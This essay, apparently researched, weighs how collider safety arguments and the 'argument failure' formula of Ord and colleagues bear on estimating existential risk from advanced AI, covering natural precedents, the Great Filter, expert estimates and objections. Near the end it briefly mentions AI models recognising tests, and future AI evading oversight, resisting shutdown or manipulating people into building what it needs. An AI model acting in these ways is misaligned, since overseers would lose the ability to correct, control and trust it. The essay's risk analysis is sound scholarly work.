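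In 2008 Giddings and Mangano addressed that objection by adding arguments from electric charge and the survival of dense stars. The case was much stronger than in 1999, and it is reasonable for physicists to improve an argument when theories change. But the figure of 10⁻²² measured how weak gravity would be if the usual theory held at short distances. It was never the probability of a disaster, because it didn't include the chance that the theory might fail at those distances.

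### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, generalised this point. Besides colliders, they mention asteroids, climate models and hospital drug charts, but they do not discuss AI. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

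P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is unsound. This is argument failure, and the second term is the risk that comes with it.

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is about 10⁻⁹. The second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the reported figure even smaller would hardly change the total.

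An argument can fail because of a flaw in its theory, model or calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

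Small chances of error add up in a long argument. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' paper. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the paper's upper limit on the yearly risk of disaster.

Ord and colleagues looked at retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

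These retraction figures are weak evidence about physics. Most of the papers were about medicine, where the error rate may be higher, and some were retracted for misconduct. But many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate could be higher than the figures. A retraction also doesn't show that a paper's conclusion was false. The history of RHIC's safety case is more relevant, but a handful of mistakes in a few papers can't establish an error rate.

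Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive and an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They assumed, generously in their view, that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound. The probability of disaster if it was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be confident of that, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word.

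Separate arguments can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in a million cases. But if a tenth of the first argument's failures come from a mistake that also ruins the second, both fail about once in 10,000 cases. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for providing three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. The first two rely on similar quantum principles, so the third, based on dense stars, probably adds the most. Ord and colleagues also recommended that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that there is a danger.

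### Objections to the method

When the reported probability is one in a billion, uncertainty about the argument will almost always raise the estimated risk, because almost any estimate of the risk if the argument fails will be higher. Uncertainty could as easily lower the estimate when the reported probability is moderate.

A more serious worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but people still have to judge when a mechanism is plausible enough to count, and much of the disagreement between physicists and their critics was about that judgment.

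*Probing the Improbable* could itself be wrong, so its method also applies to its own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and people should take reported probabilities at face value. The overall risk in the earlier example would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

The weakest part of the method is P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, yet their verdict on the LHC depends on it. In their first example they set it at one in 1,000. With that value, the expected death toll from the LHC would be 650, within their limit of 1,000. At one in 100, it would be 6,500.

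A defender of the LHC could say that the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails should be far lower, because a mistake in a paper about white dwarfs does not make black holes stable. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction shows that an argument can be flawed and its conclusion still stand. But many of the reasons for thinking a disaster unlikely are already part of the safety argument, so we can't count them again after supposing that it has failed. Ord and colleagues don't claim to know the right probability. They ask those who want to run the experiment to argue for a low one. This is reasonable when the possible loss is so large, but it rests on a view about who should bear the burden of proof and doesn't measure the risk.

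The philosopher and historian of science Robert Crease rejects appeals to unknown dangers altogether. *Unknown unknowns* (Crease, 2016) responds to a *Huffington Post* article which claimed that the LHC might destroy the world in ways nobody had thought of. Crease calls this argument a fallacy because it turns a lack of evidence into a reason to act. He distinguishes established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from "fictive" ones, which people derive from assumptions they cannot check, and he thinks it would be folly to act on fictive ones.

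Crease does not mention Ord and colleagues, and his criticism applies to only part of their method. Scientists can observe how often published arguments turn out to be wrong, even if the data for physics are poor. P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, is much closer to what he calls fictive. But so is the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, because it depends on assumptions about strangelets, which nobody has ever seen. Anyone who dismisses such probabilities has to do so whether they suggest danger or safety.

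## Whether nature has tested anything like advanced AI

Physicists and their critics disagreed about how strongly cosmic-ray collisions supported the safety of colliders, but both accepted that the collisions had happened. For advanced AI, it isn't clear which past events would be equivalent to those collisions.

Tegmark and Bostrom touched on this problem in 2005. They warned that their limit on natural disasters does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only after someone develops a technology, such as nuclear war or extinction through engineered microbes. Their paper lists hostile robots as a natural danger, alongside asteroids, but these are alien machines that colonise space and would arrive regardless of human activity. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent extended his objection about formation dates to these robots, which would probably seek out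 planets that already exist. Even if the limit holds for alien machines, it does not cover the danger from machines that people build.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival to set an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. With a constant yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. We could only observe a history in which we survived, but this selection effect would badly distort the result only if intelligent observers could hardly ever have appeared early. The limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face, and they include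 artificial general intelligence among the future technologies whose risks people should be slow to dismiss.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote both that paper and *Probing the Improbable*, explained the difference in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020). Someone who starts out thinking that asteroids are a very plausible cause of extinction should lower that estimate because humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries. Ord sees no similar way to lower an initial estimate for human-made dangers.

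*When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, contrasts AI researchers with the physicists at the Brookhaven collider and on the Manhattan Project, who had accepted ways to calculate the risk. AI researchers have no agreed method, and no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

### What a reassuring record needs

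CERN could tell the public that whatever the LHC would do had already happened naturally many times. For that to be reassuring, several conditions had to hold together:

| Condition | Colliders | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of event | Yes: particles collide in both cases | Doubtful: brains evolved, and alien AI is hypothetical |
| Equal or greater intensity | Yes: many cosmic rays exceed LHC energies | No known case beyond human ability |
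| Many repetitions | Yes: more than 3 × 10²² on Earth | One human-level species surviving on Earth, and an unknown number elsewhere |
| Products that behave alike | Partly: the LHC's products can be much slower | Unknown |
| Visible survivors whose survival our own existence does not presuppose | Yes for planets and stars, no for vacuum decay | None that clearly faced the same danger |

The collider case failed the fourth condition for neutral black holes, so Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and used well-tested physics to connect those stars with the Earth. Anyone who wants to extend a natural record to AI needs a similarly well-tested way to connect the two.

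### The evolution of human intelligence

Evolution has already produced one species, humans, with general intelligence far beyond that of anything before it. Humans spread over the whole planet without any precautions in place, and life continued. If this counts as a test of what happens when a much more capable mind appears, the result might seem reassuring.

The result looks worse for the species that were in the position people would be in with advanced AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom writes that our species' superior technology probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and the Denisovans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also think that our lineage probably drove some of its relatives extinct, and call this an early form of human-made extinction risk. Ord makes a similar point about living animals, arguing that blackbirds and orangutans do not control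 their own future because humans have abilities that they lack.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), deny that intelligence decides which species survives. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to a mass extinction that killed off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues argue that one species destroys another by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. AI in 2023 did none of these things, and it depended on people for electricity and chips.

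This is a good reply to the claim that cleverer species naturally eliminate the rest, but it doesn't make evolution a reassuring test. If the outcome depends more on resources and environment than on intelligence, the survival of most species alongside humans is weak evidence about machines with different needs. The evidence is also limited to one species that reached human-level intelligence and survived, over hundreds of thousands of years, whereas people can copy software almost instantly.

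### The empty sky

Other planets could in principle supply the repeated trials of advanced AI that Earth lacks. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term Great Filter for whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Part of the filter may lie ahead of us, as a disaster that usually strikes civilisations at about our stage. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis (2015) quotes Hanson as saying that this disaster can't be an unfriendly superintelligent AI. An AI that destroyed its makers and then used the resources of other stars should be visible, and astronomers see no sign of one.

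In an earlier version of the post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis concluded that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should think that AI is the main danger. Someone convinced that AI is the main danger should think that most of the filter is behind us, so that few civilisations get this far.

Katja Grace had taken the argument further in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If people are about to set off an AI explosion that fills the reachable universe, ours must be the first civilisation in this part of it to get so far. Grace combined this with the self-indication assumption (SIA), a disputed rule that favours hypotheses under which more observers are in our situation. Suppose there is room for only one civilisation like ours if such civilisations go on to fill the universe, but there are a million if they never do. SIA then multiplies the odds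 that they never do by a million. Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, an AI explosion becomes much less likely if AIs are among the observers one might have been, and much more likely if they aren't.

Even without these puzzles, we could infer little from an empty sky, because we don't know how many civilisations have built advanced AI. Suppose that N civilisations within sight have built it, and that each had a chance q of causing a visible expansion. The expected number of expansions is Nq, and an empty sky suggests that Nq is small. Physicists had measured the flux of cosmic rays, so they knew that the number of collisions was enormous and that the chance of disaster from each had to be tiny. For AI, N could be zero, so q could be large even though Nq is small. Xu and Shulman, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, cite an analysis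 with more than 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins, which leaves a high chance that we are alone.

Readers of Lewis's earlier post found other gaps. An AI with no use for other stars could destroy its makers without leaving a visible trace. One that expanded at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of it, so few observers would ever see it. Another reader answered that if such expansions were common, most civilisations with empty skies would have appeared earlier in the universe's history than ours did. Tegmark and Bostrom had reasoned similarly about vacuum decay.

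A friendly AI that spread through space would be as visible as a hostile one, so we can't tell from an empty sky which kind is more likely. Grace's use of SIA is also an odd source of comfort, because it lowers the estimated chance of an AI explosion by raising the chance that something else stops civilisations first.

### AI systems already in use

Existing AI systems are a better candidate in one respect, because they are the same kind of thing as advanced AI. People can study them directly, the record grows every day, and none has caused a global catastrophe.

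But the systems in that record are less capable than the ones in question. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Their record therefore can't show whether more capable systems would be safe, just as cosmic rays below the LHC's energy could not show whether the LHC was safe.

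Nobody has a tested model of how an AI system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable, which limits how much evidence each generation provides about the next. Physicists had a tested model connecting RHIC to the LHC when they used measurements from the first to judge the risk of strangelets at the second, and it implied that strangelets would become rarer as the energy rose. Axios lists long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown among the abilities that AI would have to improve for a disaster to be possible, so on that account the danger would grow with capability.

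AI models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

### Two decisions without a natural record

Scientists have faced possible catastrophes before without a natural record to check. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They couldn't test this safely, but AI Impacts notes that they understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk, and were satisfied enough with the results to explode the first bomb in 1945.

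Accounts differ about what the calculation showed. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck recalled Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, telling her that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. Ord adds that many of the scientists still worried that their calculations had missed something. They had some reason to worry, since nine years after the first test, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb badly underestimated its yield even though they too understood the relevant theory.

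Biologists had much less theory to rely on. In 1972, Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but other scientists persuaded him not to, in case the bacteria escaped. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked for a pause on certain experiments, and biologists observed it even though some disagreed. The 1975 Asilomar conference allowed most of the research to resume under strict rules but barred work with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding.

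Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. As experiments proved mostly safe, the authorities relaxed many of the rules.

AI is closer to recombinant DNA than to the atmosphere calculation, because researchers have neither a natural record of it nor a trusted theory. The biologists at Asilomar, though, could start with weak organisms and keep the dangerous ones out of the laboratory. That approach suits AI only if early failures are survivable, researchers learn from them, and people agree to wait. In 2023, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed an open letter calling for a pause on the most advanced systems, but at the end of that year AI Impacts found no sign that one had begun.

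### Estimates without a safety argument

Most figures for the risk from AI are personal judgments, because there is no record or calculation to base them on. Axios collected several in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the risk at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and Elon Musk has said about 20%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

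By disaster, some of these people mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Journalists tend to quote well-known people with strong opinions, so the list doesn't show what the field as a whole believes. An earlier survey that AI Impacts cites is a better guide to that. The median AI researcher in it gave a 5–10% chance of outcomes such as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. But surveying more people doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Hinton himself calls any such number "a wild guess".

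Ord reached his own 2020 estimate of 10% by multiplying two probabilities: a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. Anyone who disagrees can say which probability is wrong, but both are still judgments.

Ord and colleagues' correction for argument failure matters little here, because it has the most effect when an argument yields a tiny probability. According to Johnson, Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ of a black-hole disaster at the LHC. If there is one chance in a million that the reasoning behind such a figure is wrong, and one chance in a million of disaster in that case, the total is about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. When the estimate is already moderately high, Ord and colleagues say, the same kind of correction might only raise it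 from 10% to 10.001%.

"Probing the Improbable" does not discuss AI, but its formula for adjusting a risk estimate when the argument behind it might be wrong also applies to AI. Critics of the LHC asked whether they could trust a very strong safety argument. Nobody has yet produced an argument that looks sound and puts the risk from advanced AI at one in a billion, so there is no tiny estimate for the formula to overturn. Doubts about larger estimates can move them up or down. If an argument puts the risk at 10% and has an even chance of being wrong, the total risk is 5% plus half of P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. That total could be anything from 5% to 55%.

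In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price thinks that people must use rough probabilities anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials. He also considers the objection that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything, however improbable the disaster. He replies that this doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. His reply works only for people who give those probabilities some weight.

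### Objections to asking for a precedent

Requiring a natural precedent would rule out far more than AI. In *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a proposal that he thought amounted to such a requirement. Under it, a scientist could weigh a rock but could not purify radium, and could X-ray the rock only after showing that exactly similar X-rays hit rocks all the time. The LHC would also be forbidden, because its collisions are as energetic as those of cosmic rays but not exactly the same. Marie Curie died from effects of radiation that nobody then understood, but radiation therapy has since saved many more people than the research killed.

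Yudkowsky is also among the most pessimistic people about AI. AI Impacts quotes his view that a powerful system built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody". The two positions are consistent because he fears AI on the grounds that he expects it to pursue goals that conflict with human survival, not merely because it is new.

The general record of invention is poor evidence about any particular invention, even though many technologies, including recombinant DNA, have turned out safe without a precedent. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn one that destroys the civilisation that invents it, which he attributes to luck rather than care. The selection effect applies here too, because a civilisation that had drawn such a ball would not have survived to examine its record.

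Ord acknowledges that the lack of a reassuring record is also no evidence of danger. He finds a little comfort in the past, because if people came through natural disasters by being resilient, that resilience should help against new dangers too. Their survival is no evidence of this if they simply met few disasters. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) gives another reason to doubt extinction, which is that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live.

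Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. An AI could do without people only if machines ran mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and they expect each major step towards that to give people a chance to notice and intervene. They compare worrying about extinction by AI now with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. They think the danger shouldn't rank with pandemics and nuclear war, though they don't think research on it should stop.

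Richards and colleagues give specific reasons for a low risk, not just an estimate. They also make a testable prediction that warning signs should appear well before an AI system could manage without human help. But their argument relies on people recognising those signs and being willing to stop. They admit that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needed, and propose better public education and software to resist manipulation. No one has shown that these measures would work against a system more capable than the people using them.
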